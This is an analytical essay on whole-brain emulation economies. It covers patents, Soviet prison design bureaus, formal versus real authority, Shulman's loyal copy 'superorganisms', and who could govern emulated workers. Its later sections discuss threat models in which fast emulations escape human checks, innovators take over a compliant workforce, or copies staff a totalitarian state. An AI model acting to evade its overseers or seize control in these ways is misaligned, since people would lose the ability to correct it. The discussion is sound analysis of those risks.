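Employers can protect an innovator's profits by making copying harder or by making imitators pay. In Rogers's model, if secrecy forces imitators to lose 10 per cent of the benefit working out what the innovator did, the share of innovators rises to 50 per cent, but everyone still earns 6. If imitators instead pay innovators a licence fee of 0.73, the industry reaches its best mixture of innovators and imitators. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* has a similar result for opinions, in which a benefit from being listened to keeps some people thinking for themselves.

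A licensed patent comes close to such a fee. Shvadron found that firms that unexpectedly lost some patent protection then did less follow-up research in the affected areas. He concludes that stronger patents encourage corporate research but shift it from large firms to smaller ones. Patents would therefore do more to preserve independent innovators than to keep them inside the pump firm.

Rivals can also invent around a patent, as the oil companies did with Houdry's cracking process in about six years. At a thousand times human speed, six years of thinking would take about two days, so patents would protect inventions longest in fields where experiments are slow.

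Secrecy would be easier with emulations than with people, because an employer could stop a copy from leaving or talking to outsiders. But closing off the department would also keep its papers from outside scientists, who often extend a firm's published work in ways that the firm can use. Shvadron found that such follow-up research led firms to do more science and file more patents.

### Large employers, clans and public money

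An employer that owned every pump maker would lose nothing to imitators. By Lucking and colleagues' estimates, it would earn 58 per cent a year on extra research instead of 14. If the gain rises in proportion to the share owned, an employer that owned a quarter of the affected firms would earn about 25 per cent.

History fits this fairly well. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (2025) found that early corporate science came mostly from large firms that used advanced technology and faced few competitors, and that the research seems to have benefited them. But a firm without rivals cannot earn the $10 in every $14 that comes from taking their business. It would capture more of the value of a new pump, but it would also risk less by not designing one.

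A clan of copies of one engineer might profit from a new idea without owning any pump firms. If the copies worked for most of the industry, one copy's idea could make all the others more useful. But if competition kept wages close to the cost of hardware, then to profit the clan would have to collect royalties or limit its own numbers.

Governments can pay for innovators whose employers cannot recover the cost. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) examines how federal research spending affects American productivity. Its estimate of the return on non-defence research is 140 to 210 per cent, according to ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank. Governments can also promise to buy the result. Arora and Belenzon write that during the Cold War, American firms that won a research contest could expect a production contract afterwards. Such guarantees have since become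 much less common, which may be another reason why corporate science declined.

### What if a rival steals the innovator?

All these remedies protect ideas. An emulation is also a file, and a rival that obtained the file could run the inventor herself.

In Rogers's model, imitation is limited because copied information goes out of date. Stealing an innovator avoids that limit, because she can study the world as it is now. Suppose an innovator costs 4 units: 3 to find, test and train her, and 1 to run her. If her owner earns 6 units after these costs, a thief who pays only to run her earns 9. Thieves would still want innovators, so innovation would continue for a time. But every employer would rather steal the next great innovator than pay to discover her, and the stolen ones would gradually become less flexible with age, so the shortage would shift from innovations to innovators.

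Patents would help only a little. A rival has to sell its pumps openly, so the owner can see whether they infringe, but the old patent doesn't cover a different pump designed by the stolen inventor. The owner would then have to prove that the inventor was running on hardware the rival controls. Secrecy would fail completely after one theft, since the file would contain everything the inventor knew, including designs she hadn't yet mentioned.

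The split itself offers some protection against theft. Guarding fifty innovators in one building is much easier than guarding a million workers spread across the world. An independent innovator may also be less useful to a thief than a compliant worker, because she might refuse to help, and the thief couldn't easily tell whether she was holding back her best ideas. But the thief could restart her from the same file as often as it liked, each time telling her a different story about who she was working for.

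A large employer would have fewer rivals but would lose more from one theft. Public funding would preserve the split best, because a government that paid to find and train inventors could let every employer run them, leaving domestic firms nothing to steal. It would also pay the 3 units once for the whole economy instead of once for each firm. But every pump maker would then run copies of the same few people, who would tend to overlook the same ideas.

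## What happened when the Soviet state confined or privileged its scientists?

Stalin's Soviet Union is the closest historical parallel to a national workforce split between a compliant majority and a few independent innovators. The state employed nearly every scientist and demanded obedience from everyone, but it still needed a few people who could design aircraft, rockets and nuclear weapons.

Caplan uses the Soviet nuclear programme, which dates from this period, as an example of terror motivating complex work. He wrote on Econlib that its scientists "worked in the shadow of death" and reached their goal quickly. Hanson had asked who thinks torture would make today's most productive people more productive in the long run, and Caplan replied that he does, provided they can't quit.

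Hanson pointed out that Stalin's forced labourers weren't known for high productivity. Caplan answered that the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximise output. He has some support from the economists Gerhard Toews and Pierre-Louis Vézina, who found no evidence that planners had economic aims when choosing which camps to send educated prisoners to, according to the American Economic Association's *The Gulags and the intelligentsia* (2025). A fairer test of Caplan's claim is what happened when the state confined or threatened people to get inventions out of them.

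### What a threat needs in order to work

Caplan qualified his claim. Because an owner who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten, terror is wasteful unless the owner knows what each worker can achieve. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) models ordinary Soviet workers and shows how much depends on this knowledge.

In the simplest version, a worker who slacks saves effort worth *e* a month but has a chance *q* each month of going to prison for life. Let *g* be the monthly difference in welfare between working life and prison, and *r* the monthly rate at which the worker discounts the future. Losing *g* every month forever is a loss of *g*/*r*, so the threat works only if *q* × *g*/*r* is at least *e*. The gap between working life and prison must therefore be at least

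*r* × *e* / *q*

Suppose the effort is worth 100 roubles a month and the discount rate is 1 per cent. If the employer has a one-in-ten chance each month of catching a slacker, as with a fitter at the pump firm who skips bolts, a gap of 10 roubles is enough. If the chance is one in 10,000, as with an engineer who keeps an idea to herself, the gap has to be 10,000 roubles.

Failure is easier to see than slacking, so an employer could punish failure instead. But the engineer would then avoid risks, just as a trial copy would if its survival depended on the result.

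### The prison laboratories

From the 1930s to the 1950s, the Soviet secret police (the NKVD for much of that time) ran design offices called sharashkas, where imprisoned engineers and scientists worked in their own professions. At an early one in Leningrad, described by the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, architects helped design the secret police's headquarters. Prisoners at a later one, in the city's Kresty prison, designed artillery.

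The system of prison design offices grew after the purges of 1936 to 1938. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison, 2004) uses Soviet archives to describe how the NKVD arrested many leading aircraft designers, including Andrei Tupolev, and set them to work on new designs. In custody, Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber and Vladimir Petlyakov's designed the Pe-2. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet missile programme, first went to the Kolyma labour camps. He wrote to Stalin and to Lavrentiy Beria, head of the secret police, asking to return to his work, but neither helped. He eventually reached a prison design office in Kazan, apparently because Tupolev wanted to recruit him.

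Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* quotes the prisoner Lev Kopelev, who remembered warmth, decent food, a mattress with a sheet, and guards who addressed prisoners politely. The alternative was often hard labour in Siberia. Prisoners who solved their assigned problem could hope for release, and some for honours. Harrison reports that in 1947 two ministers asked Stalin to decorate former "enemies of the people" who worked in the Leningrad artillery bureau.

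These offices produced useful weapons. Lateral Magazine cites an NKVD report of 20 completed projects, 12 of which went into mass production. Factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s. But the report covers only projects the prisoners finished, and the NKVD had an interest in praising its own prisons. Tupolev was also an eminent designer before his arrest. To learn what prison added, we would need to know what he and his colleagues would have built in those years if they had stayed free.

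The historian Asif Siddiqi points to a loss that the NKVD's list leaves out. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarises his work as showing that the police were under the illusion that forced labour was free, and even targeted people in useful professions, such as geologists. The geologists they "recruited" had usually been doing useful work already, and that work was interrupted.

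### Building to a known goal

A bomber suits a prison laboratory because the customer can specify its speed and range and then measure them. Rockets were a much less certain prospect in the 1930s. At the main Soviet rocket institute, some engineers wanted artillery rockets soon, while others, including Korolev, wanted to develop liquid-fuelled rockets that might one day reach space. According to Harrison, Siddiqi argues that these disputes grew more bitter because the institute had too little money to settle them by experiment.

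In a climate of fear, engineers could also settle their disputes by denouncing rivals. In 1937 Korneev, the head of a rival bureau, sent Stalin slanderous accusations against the institute's director. The police arrested the director and several colleagues, and shot Georgy Langemak, who had developed the rocket launcher later known as the Katyusha. Langemak's successor took credit for the launcher. Korneev's bureau worked on long-term projects and had no weapon to show for 1938. The government had closed it by the end of 1939, and Korneev also ended up in prison. Korolev's rocket glider flew in 1940, while he was a prisoner.

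Harrison's main finding is that the state gave designers more freedom when nobody yet knew what would work. From 1932, inventors of jet and rocket engines proposed their own projects and competed for money. Once German and British jets had flown, officials took back control. The plan for 1947 listed 48 aircraft-engine projects, each with technical requirements and a deadline. By then the goal was largely to copy foreign engines. In 1945 Arkhip Lyulka's Soviet turbojet was about as developed as Frank Whittle's British one had been in 1939, so the first Soviet jet fighters used copies of German engines, and the MiG-15 used a British engine design.

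Harrison thinks curiosity and the prospect of being first motivated the inventors more than pay did. Some hid their progress from rivals even when a superior ordered them to share it. When they could no longer be first, the state began to offer large prizes, including 600,000 roubles for Lyulka, about 100 times his monthly salary. The prizes may reflect how badly Stalin wanted jets, but they are hard to explain if fear was enough to motivate the inventors.

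Harrison does argue that fear partly made up for weak limits on spending. Officials found it hard to stop funding a failing project, because finishing it always looked cheap compared with what they had already spent. The arrests made threats against designers believable. Such threats can discourage people from promising too much, but they don't help them think of anything new.

Confinement can also make research less truthful. According to *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag*, scientists in the camps' medical laboratories had to produce work their administrators liked, so they kept quiet about the mass starvation around them. Aircraft designers would find it harder to hide a failure, because the aircraft wouldn't fly.

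### The nuclear programme

After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet nuclear project, to ask for whatever he liked (Carnegie Quarterly, *Stalin & the Bomb*, 1995). By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, according to the historian David Holloway (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018). About 100,000 of them worked in the weapons laboratory and the nuclear plants, and most of the rest mined uranium or did construction work. Skilled prisoners built many of the secret towns and factories (The Moscow Times, *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*), while the scientists had every available luxury, according to The Independent.

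Beria ran the bomb project, and its designers expected to go to prison if the bomb failed. A story circulated that he had listed the punishment each scientist would receive for failure, and that after the successful test he replaced "execution" with the country's highest honour. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

The physicists had reasons besides fear to work hard. Holloway found that they believed their country needed the bomb to defend itself and wanted to prove the worth of Soviet science. Some of this evidence comes from the memories of people who survived and succeeded, many of whom could not talk openly for decades. Physics Today describes a conference in the 1990s as the first open opportunity for some of them to tell their stories. Physicists could also decline to take part, as Andrei Sakharov did more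 than once before he joined the work on the hydrogen bomb. Because fear, patriotism, curiosity and privilege all gave them reasons to work hard, nobody can say how much fear contributed.

The project was also slower than Caplan suggests. Kurchatov first promised a bomb in 1947, and the test took place in August 1949, four years after Stalin made the bomb his top priority. The United States took slightly less time, from Roosevelt's approval in October 1941 to the test in July 1945, and it didn't threaten to shoot its physicists. The comparison is rough, because the war had devastated the Soviet Union, which didn't know where it would find enough uranium, but Soviet scientists had stolen plans to work from.

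Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium design. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to be quick. Carnegie Quarterly estimates that without espionage the Soviets would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. So the physicists could have built one without the stolen design, but the threat of punishment gave them a good reason to copy it.

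The American bomb also gave Beria a much-needed way to check the scientists' work. When a physicist showed him a piece of plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. The physicist told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria said that someone could have heated it. After the Soviet test, he asked a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 whether this one looked the same. The project therefore met Caplan's condition, that the master must know what the workers can achieve, unusually well. The pump firm would have no such check on a pump that nobody had built before.

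The hydrogen bomb is better evidence that people under guard can be original. In 1948 the government set up two groups to study it and showed only one of them what Fuchs had reported about American ideas. Sakharov, who was in the other group, proposed alternating layers of two kinds of fuel, and the Soviet Union tested this design first, in August 1953. He and Yakov Zeldovich later found a much more powerful design, which was tested in November 1955. Holloway sees no sign that either design came from espionage, although American tests had encouraged the search for the second. Sakharov had the first idea while Stalin was alive, but the second came after Stalin had died and his successors had executed Beria, so terror evidently wasn't necessary for it.

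### Why did physics do better than genetics?

Physicists could say things that were dangerous for other people. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory, openly defended genetics when the state had condemned it. A Communist Party group came to investigate, but Khariton told Beria he needed Altshuler, and Beria left him alone. In 1949 officials planned a conference to bring physics into line with Marxist philosophy. Stalin cancelled it and told Beria to "leave them in peace", according to The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995).

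Geneticists had no such protection. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their environment, and that genes did not exist. According to an essay on Soviet science in The Point, he won Stalin's support, which he announced in August 1948, and the state then banned genetics. The country's leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had already died of malnutrition in prison. Lysenko dominated Soviet biology until 1965.

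One likely reason for the difference is that Stalin needed the physicists' results and would know at once if a nuclear test failed, whereas Lysenko could blame a bad harvest on the weather or the farmers. But this can't be the whole explanation. The Point describes Lysenko's success as untypical and notes that the Soviet Union also produced brilliant mathematics and geology.

Physics had suffered too. Soviet physicists wrote a sixth of the articles in the leading journal *Zeitschrift für Physik* in 1926 and none by 1937, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia’s century of scientific autarky*. The decline was partly due to the NKVD restricting publication, so it is better evidence of lost contact with foreign scientists than of lost ability.

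The bomb project relied on people who had trained before the worst of this isolation. Khariton had taken his doctorate at Cambridge, and by 1941 he and Zeldovich had calculated, without help from spies, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. The project shows that a repressive state can use talented scientists it already has, but it is weaker evidence that such a state can keep producing them.

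### Did the freedom stay within physics?

Pyotr Kapitsa, who later won a Nobel Prize, was one of two scientists on the committee that supervised the Soviet bomb project. Late in 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score, and in a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter. He also wanted countries to cooperate on peaceful atomic energy. Kapitsa was right that Beria didn't understand physics, but he withdrew from the committee, and by mid-1946 he had no position in the project. The state built its bomb without Kapitsa because it had other good physicists, whereas a firm with only ten templates would find it harder to do without one.

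Physicists' freedom did more damage to official policy in biology. The state had given them this freedom because it wanted weapons, but they used some of it to protect genetics, which the state had banned. The bomb designers' institutes sheltered geneticists by calling their research "radiation biology", and according to The Point these geneticists emerged in 1965 to overthrow Lysenko. The state benefited, since its ban had been a disaster for biology.

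Sakharov took longer to become a problem for the government. After the November 1955 test he saw birds writhing on the ground with their eyes burnt out, and began to think about his own responsibility. He campaigned to limit nuclear tests while continuing to design weapons, including the largest bomb ever exploded, in 1961. In 1968 he sent an essay abroad on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom, and the government removed him from secret work. He then campaigned for human rights, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, and spent 1980 to 1986 in internal exile.

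An employer could consider this a success, because the state got two decades of work from Sakharov before dismissing him, and most of his colleagues never became dissidents. Khariton remained scientific director of the weapons laboratory until 1992. But no loyalty test in 1948 could have detected opinions that Sakharov formed later, partly because of his work. Kurchatov was also horrified by what he saw in 1955 and turned from weapons to fusion power.

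A single dissident can also have disproportionate influence if the state has made him eminent. Sakharov had earned many honours by designing bombs for the Soviet government, and Holloway thinks the honours gave him some protection when he began to criticise it.

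## Who would control the independent few?

Beria had the right to overrule the Soviet bomb physicists, but he couldn't judge their physics. The pump firm's chief engineer would be in a similar position with an inventor who understands her new pump better than he does. He would have formal authority, but she might make most of the decisions.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide well

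*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about several possible projects. A superior who learns enough picks the project he likes best. If he learns nothing, he approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior could have refused.

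He approves the inventor's suggestion only because their interests are fairly close. If he thought her favourite project might ruin the firm, he would do better to reject anything he couldn't check.

He could try to regain control by learning more about pumps, but this makes the inventor less willing to work on designs of her own, since he will overrule her more often. Let *E* be the chance that the chief engineer knows which design he prefers, and *e* the chance that the inventor finds the one she prefers. If her favourite earns the firm a fraction α of what his would, the firm's expected profit, as a share of the best possible, is

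*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α

Suppose that α is 0.8 and that she would find a good design 80 per cent of the time if nobody overruled her. Suppose also that *e* falls in proportion to the chance of being overruled.

| Chance that the chief engineer knows which design he prefers | Chance that the inventor finds a good design | Expected profit, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 64% |
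| 20% | 64% | 61% |
| 40% | 48% | 63% |
| 60% | 32% | 70% |
| 80% | 16% | 83% |

So a chief engineer who knows a little does more harm than one who knows nothing, even if his time is free. With these numbers, his knowledge helps only if he can pick a design more than about 44 per cent of the time.

Inspection has the opposite effect on a fitter. Everyone knows beforehand what a loose bolt looks like, so a fitter who expects more checks will take more care. Aghion and Tirole draw the same contrast with embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong.

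The chief engineer could promise to leave the inventor alone, but he would be tempted to break the promise whenever he preferred another design. Giving her the formal right to decide makes the promise believable. Aghion and Tirole also describe weaker commitments. A superior with too many subordinates can't study each one's work, and one who will deal with them for years may want a reputation for interfering only in important matters. Or the inventor could start a project without approval, leaving the chief engineer to stop it later at some cost. If scrapping a prototype costs $1 million, he will do it only when he expects to save more than that.

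Control also affects what an inventor tells her superior. In the model, if he can overrule her, she gains from educating him only if his favourite project is worth enough to her. For example, if she finds a good design half the time and his favourite is worth only 30 per cent as much to her as her own, she is better off keeping him ignorant. An inventor with the final say doesn't have this reason for secrecy, so the firm might learn more about her work if it gave up the right to stop it.

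Aghion and Tirole predict that superiors will keep control of the subjects they know best. At the pump firm, that means seals. This is usually sensible, since a well-informed superior has less need of a subordinate's initiative, but the firm created the independent department because its experts might be wrong about the things they know best. (The model assumes that an informed superior really is right about what suits him.)

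### Why a ruler might prefer a worse adviser

An employer also has to worry about being replaced. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that an able adviser is more dangerous to a dictator than a less able one, because he can better judge when a plot is likely to succeed and so when betrayal would benefit him. The political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of a dictator's choice between loyalty and competence.

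Suppose an able adviser brings a ruler 3 more units a year than a mediocre one, but raises the yearly chance of a successful coup from 1 to 5 per cent. A ruler who would lose 50 units in a coup should hire the able adviser, because the extra expected loss is only 2 units a year. A ruler who would lose 100 should hire the mediocre one, because the extra expected loss is 4.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival. A subordinate whom any new ruler would gladly hire has little to lose from a change of regime. According to FREE Network's *Social Mobility in Times of Revolutions and Regime Changes*, Sonin has since argued that insecure rulers replace experts with incompetent loyalists and then make disastrous decisions.

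A chief engineer can lose his job to a brilliant subordinate. If he chooses the templates for the independent department, he therefore has a reason to pass over the best candidate in favor of someone talented and grateful. The shareholders would want the best candidate, so they should give the choice to somebody whose job isn't at risk.

Copying makes the conflict less severe, because an employer can search a huge population for someone both able and loyal, but it doesn't remove it. The employer wants an inventor who will defy the chief engineer about seals but never defy anyone about who runs the company, and may not be able to tell from a record of defiance which of the two a person is prone to.

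### What human inventors can bargain with

William Shockley, who proposed the eight hurdles to publishing a paper, also showed how a talented inventor can drive other inventors away. He founded a semiconductor laboratory in California in 1955 and hired an excellent team. In May 1957 eight of them told Arnold Beckman, who was funding the laboratory, that they couldn't work under Shockley any longer. Beckman agreed to bring in a new manager and reduce Shockley's powers, then changed his mind two months later, according to PBS's *The Traitorous Eight Traitorously Leave Shockley Semiconductor* (1999). The eight resigned in September, and the next day they signed a $1.3 million contract with Fairchild Camera and Instrument to set up Fairchild Semiconductor.

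According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor founders*, Shockley's company kept working on a four-layer diode for telephone systems and missed the market for silicon transistors. Fairchild perfected a way to manufacture silicon chips and invented the integrated circuit. The Computer History Museum (2017) counts 65 later companies descended from Fairchild, including Intel, which two of Fairchild's eight founders started in 1968.

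The eight got control only by leaving Shockley's laboratory, and they could leave because someone else would pay for what they knew. The case is famous because they succeeded, so we can't use it to judge how often such departures succeed.

Non-compete agreements bar employees from joining or starting a competing firm. California does not enforce them, but many other American states do. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examines every change in state law on enforcement between 1991 and 2014. An average-sized increase in the strictness of enforcement reduced a state's patents, weighted by citations, by 16 to 18 per cent, and the effect lasted at least ten years. High-quality patents fell by at least as much as others.

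This happened even though firms spent more on research and other intangible investments once their employees were less able to leave. Johnson and colleagues think the main reason is that inventors stopped carrying knowledge between firms. Patenting fell most in the fields where mobility fell most, and patents that cited other firms' work fell about twice as much as those that didn't.

Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also find that stricter enforcement of non-compete agreements reduces innovation, and that the effect is larger for the most novel patents. In a later version (2024), they estimate that it reduces patents by 13 per cent and inventor mobility by 22 per cent on average. An employer who can stop an emulation from ever leaving has much more control than a non-compete agreement gives. The evidence suggests that this control would reduce innovation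 across the economy, although we can't tell how much from ordinary changes in state law.

The threat of leaving can raise people's pay even if they stay. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement of noncompete agreements lowers earnings because workers have fewer outside options to negotiate with. The German inventors who succeeded early seldom changed employers, but Michlbauer and Zwick found that they got large pay rises where they were. Rival firms could see these inventors' patents, so their employers presumably had to pay more to keep them.

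Some scientists use their bargaining power to get more freedom rather than more pay. The economist Scott Stern (2004) compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists received. Offers that allowed more science tended to pay less, and Stern concluded that scientists give up some pay to do science. The pattern appears only when comparing offers made to the same person, because the ablest candidates get offers with both higher pay and more freedom to do science.

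Scientists differ widely in how much they would charge to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence* asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that didn't let them publish. Some needed no extra pay. Abler and better-trained scientists wanted more, and those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who valued it mainly for help in getting jobs. An employer could find an inventor who doesn't mind secrecy, but might have to accept somewhat less ability.

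### What would an emulation have left?

An emulated inventor depends on her stored template, the hardware she runs on, and the legal right to direct her copies. Each could belong to a different owner. If she owned her template but rented hardware, she would have to earn enough to cover the rent, but she could move if a competitor charged less. She couldn't leave if one firm owned all three.

A standard bargaining model shows what this would cost her. Two sides can produce *V* together, while the inventor could get *w* without the firm and the firm could get *r* without her. They split the gain from cooperating equally, so she receives

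*w* + (*V* − *w* − *r*) / 2

Suppose her work is worth 10 to the firm, and the next-best inventor's is worth 4.

| The inventor's position | What she could get elsewhere (*w*) | What the firm could get without her (*r*) | What she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to join a rival | 5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Barred from joining a rival | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| An emulation the firm owns, with no willing substitute copy | 0 | 4 | 3 |
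| An emulation the firm owns, with a willing substitute copy | 0 | 10 | 0 |

She still receives 3 in the third case because she can refuse to come up with ideas, or at least to share them. She could receive this as money or as more freedom to choose problems, and that freedom does the firm little harm if she chooses well.

In the last case, the firm can replace the inventor with an identical mind, but this removes her bargaining power only if the copy accepts terms that she refused. The copy has the same temperament and opinion of the terms. If the first one stopped cooperating because she thought the arrangement was unjust, the second will probably think so too, and the firm is back in the third case. Copies of one inventor can therefore refuse terms collectively, as a trade union would, without coordinating. This protects her only against terms that she would refuse on reflection. It doesn't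 help a copy who is unhappy for reasons of her own, such as a bad supervisor.

### Employers who keep loyal copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman thought copying would greatly favour loyalty, because all copies of a saved state begin with the same loyalties. An organisation that trusts that state can run any number of copies and replace each with a fresh one before experience changes its values. He expected this to work with people willing to end one copy's existence for the sake of the group, and called groups of such copies superorganisms.

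Competition would then spread these loyal groups. Suppose wages have fallen to the price of hardware, 100 a day, and a loyal group is 5 per cent more productive because its members accept being replaced whenever they tire. The group can offer 105 a day for the hardware, more than other workers can afford. Shulman thought regulation might prevent this within a country, but that countries with stricter rules would risk falling behind the rest.

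Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain. Teams and firms share values more than nations do, and species likewise evolved more loyalty within small groups than within large ones. Copies doing different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. An organisation that kept going back to a single version would therefore innovate less. Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the cooperation Shulman wanted. He accepted that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than others, but not that this would extend to a whole civilisation.

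Hanson's objection is strong for inventors but weaker for everyone else. If the pump firm restores a fitter to the same saved state every morning, it loses only an occasional suggestion about bolts. An inventor might need three years of thought to reach a new design, so a firm that restored her every month would never get one. It could save a new state of her each month, but it would then have to decide whether to trust each one. The experiences that lead her to an idea might also change her loyalties, as Sakharov's work on the bomb eventually changed his.

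Employer control would therefore probably work best on the workers the firm has least reason to fear. The firm could keep a million compliant workers close to a state it trusts, but it would have to let the fifty innovators change.

### Clans that own themselves

The innovators could instead own their templates and sell designs to the pump firm, or hire themselves out for a project. They would regain the ability to leave, and the firm would have no inventor for a chief engineer to overrule, though the firm would still decide which designs to buy.

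McCluskey doubted that human owners could prevent something like this. In his comment on Econlib, he pointed out that top managers would do millennia of work between daily checks. At a million times human speed, a day is about 2,700 years. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *E* would be close to zero, so the managers would have nearly all the real authority regardless of the company's charter. McCluskey also saw no clear reason why emulations wouldn't start their own companies and become wealthy before humans could react.

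His argument assumes that a human does the checking. An owner could appoint emulations to supervise at the same speed, but would then have to trust the supervisors. Aghion and Tirole describe this chain of supervision in ordinary companies, where shareholders have limited control over directors, executives may control the directors, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

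If clans own themselves, somebody has to decide what happens inside them. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested treating all the copies of one person as a single "citizen unit". The unit would have one vote however many copies it made. It would pay for its own members, govern itself as it liked, and be held responsible as a whole for any crime.

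This would stop a clan from winning elections by copying itself, but another participant asked what would protect a copy from the rest of its clan. If members could lawfully end one another's existence, a ban on abuse would be hard to enforce. Copies also diverge, so the law would eventually have to let a copy leave its clan and count as a new person. The first participant proposed a yearly quota for such departures, tied to economic growth. Others objected that the scheme needs an authority strong enough to stop clans attacking each other, and that whoever holds that authority is the real ruler.

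Control of a split workforce depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose the pump firm has a clan of a million compliant workers, all copied from one template, and fifty innovators from fifty different templates. With one vote per copy, the compliant clan has 99.995 per cent of the votes, and an employer who directs that clan controls the result. With one vote per clan, the innovators have 50 of the 51 votes.

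### A licence from the state

A government or regulator could license innovators instead of leaving control to an employer or to the innovators themselves. It might limit the number of copies, require employers to let innovators leave, or prevent one company from holding too many of the best minds. In the bargaining example, a right to change employers would raise the inventor's payoff from 3 or nothing back to about 5.5. It would also let her carry ideas between firms, which the non-compete research suggests is valuable.

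Regulators, like the chief engineer, would know less than the inventors. This is a serious problem if they have to approve every research project, because their checks would weaken initiative as his do. The problem is much smaller if they enforce rules whose violation everyone can recognise. An inspector doesn't need to understand pumps to find out whether a firm has registered its copies or refused to let one resign.

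Such rules can be short-lived. The US Federal Trade Commission banned most non-compete agreements in 2024, but the rule was later vacated (Smith 2026, *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas*). Employers who depend on a few valuable inventors would have a strong reason to oppose a right to leave. If Shulman is right that an emulation economy might double in size within weeks, a country whose regulations slowed growth slightly could soon be much weaker than its neighbours. Licensing would then need an international agreement. Shulman suggested that joint teams from rival clans could enforce one, since neither side would have to rely on the other's inspectors.

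The state might also be the most dangerous of the three possible controllers. Shulman warned that copies of one trusted mind could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all shared the same views. There could be one such official for every resident. He noted that a government could use them to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian regime.

### Who commands the compliant majority?

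Leaders of ordinary organisations depend on people who might refuse. Suppose a director orders a fraud that needs the help of 500 employees, and any one of them could stop it by refusing or telling the police. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the director has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. If the 500 are copies of one person who respond alike, the director's chance of success is 99 per cent.

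This calculation leaves out the employer's selection for compliance, which would make a refusal even less likely. The split adds to the danger because it also gives whoever commands the majority a supply of new technology. A dictator who surrounds himself with obedient people usually gets bad advice and poor weapons, and a split workforce is meant to prevent that.

The innovators themselves could also take control. If the chief engineer can't judge their designs and approves them anyway, a million workers are already carrying out the innovators' decisions. The firm has also chosen innovators who are willing to defy their superiors. Gehlbach and his co-authors are working on a model of autocracy in which the subordinate can try to become the ruler, and the independent department could try the same. It would still need the compliant workers to accept its orders, so its success would depend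 largely on whom their template leads them to regard as the boss.

Several things could limit the danger. The innovators might come from fifty rival clans that agree on little, which would make it hard for them to conspire. Different employers would own different workforces. Hanson points out that emulations would need enforceable property rights to avoid theft and enslavement by other clans, so most clans would have an interest in courts that work. But courts would be a poor check on an employer whose compliant clan also supplied the judges and police.

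Dividing ownership also protects the innovators' initiative. Aghion and Tirole note that several owners who must agree before they intervene will intervene less often. Requiring agreement also prevents one owner from ordering the workforce to do something the others oppose. However, each owner gains less from learning what the innovators are doing, so the innovators have more real authority and may be able to abuse it more easily.

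More variety in the majority would also help, but adding a few templates achieves little if all of them are equally docile. In the fraud example, if ten templates each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, all ten would go along with it about 90 per cent of the time. If each had a 20 per cent chance, all ten would go along only about 11 per cent of the time.

A firm can get such workers without giving up ordinary compliance. Aghion and Tirole quote the economist Herbert Simon, who held that employees accept a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". A fitter can tighten bolts in whatever order she is told and still refuse to falsify a safety test. Employers have little reason to look for that limit when they choose a template, and some have a reason to avoid it, so the law would probably have to require employers to look for it.

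### The objection to owning minds

Emulations may be people whom others can wrong, as well as a risk to other people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if an emulation merits moral consideration, making its goals safe for humans could easily involve deceiving it, making it suffer or wrongly destroying it, which we would regard as a grave wrong if done to a human. They don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible, but they think there is a strong presumption against creating such minds and making their goals safe, and that developers should wait until they have resolved these problems.

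Caplan would reply that emulations aren't conscious, so nobody is harmed. Hanson would reply that an emulation can agree to the terms of its life before anyone creates it. In *Superintelligence 18* he also denied that low wages amount to slavery, since most people in history were poor without being slaves. But the template agrees to terms that the copy has to live with. Another participant in that discussion noted that some people would consent to almost anything being done to their copies because they don't identify with them. An employer looking for cheap labour would have a strong reason to choose those people.

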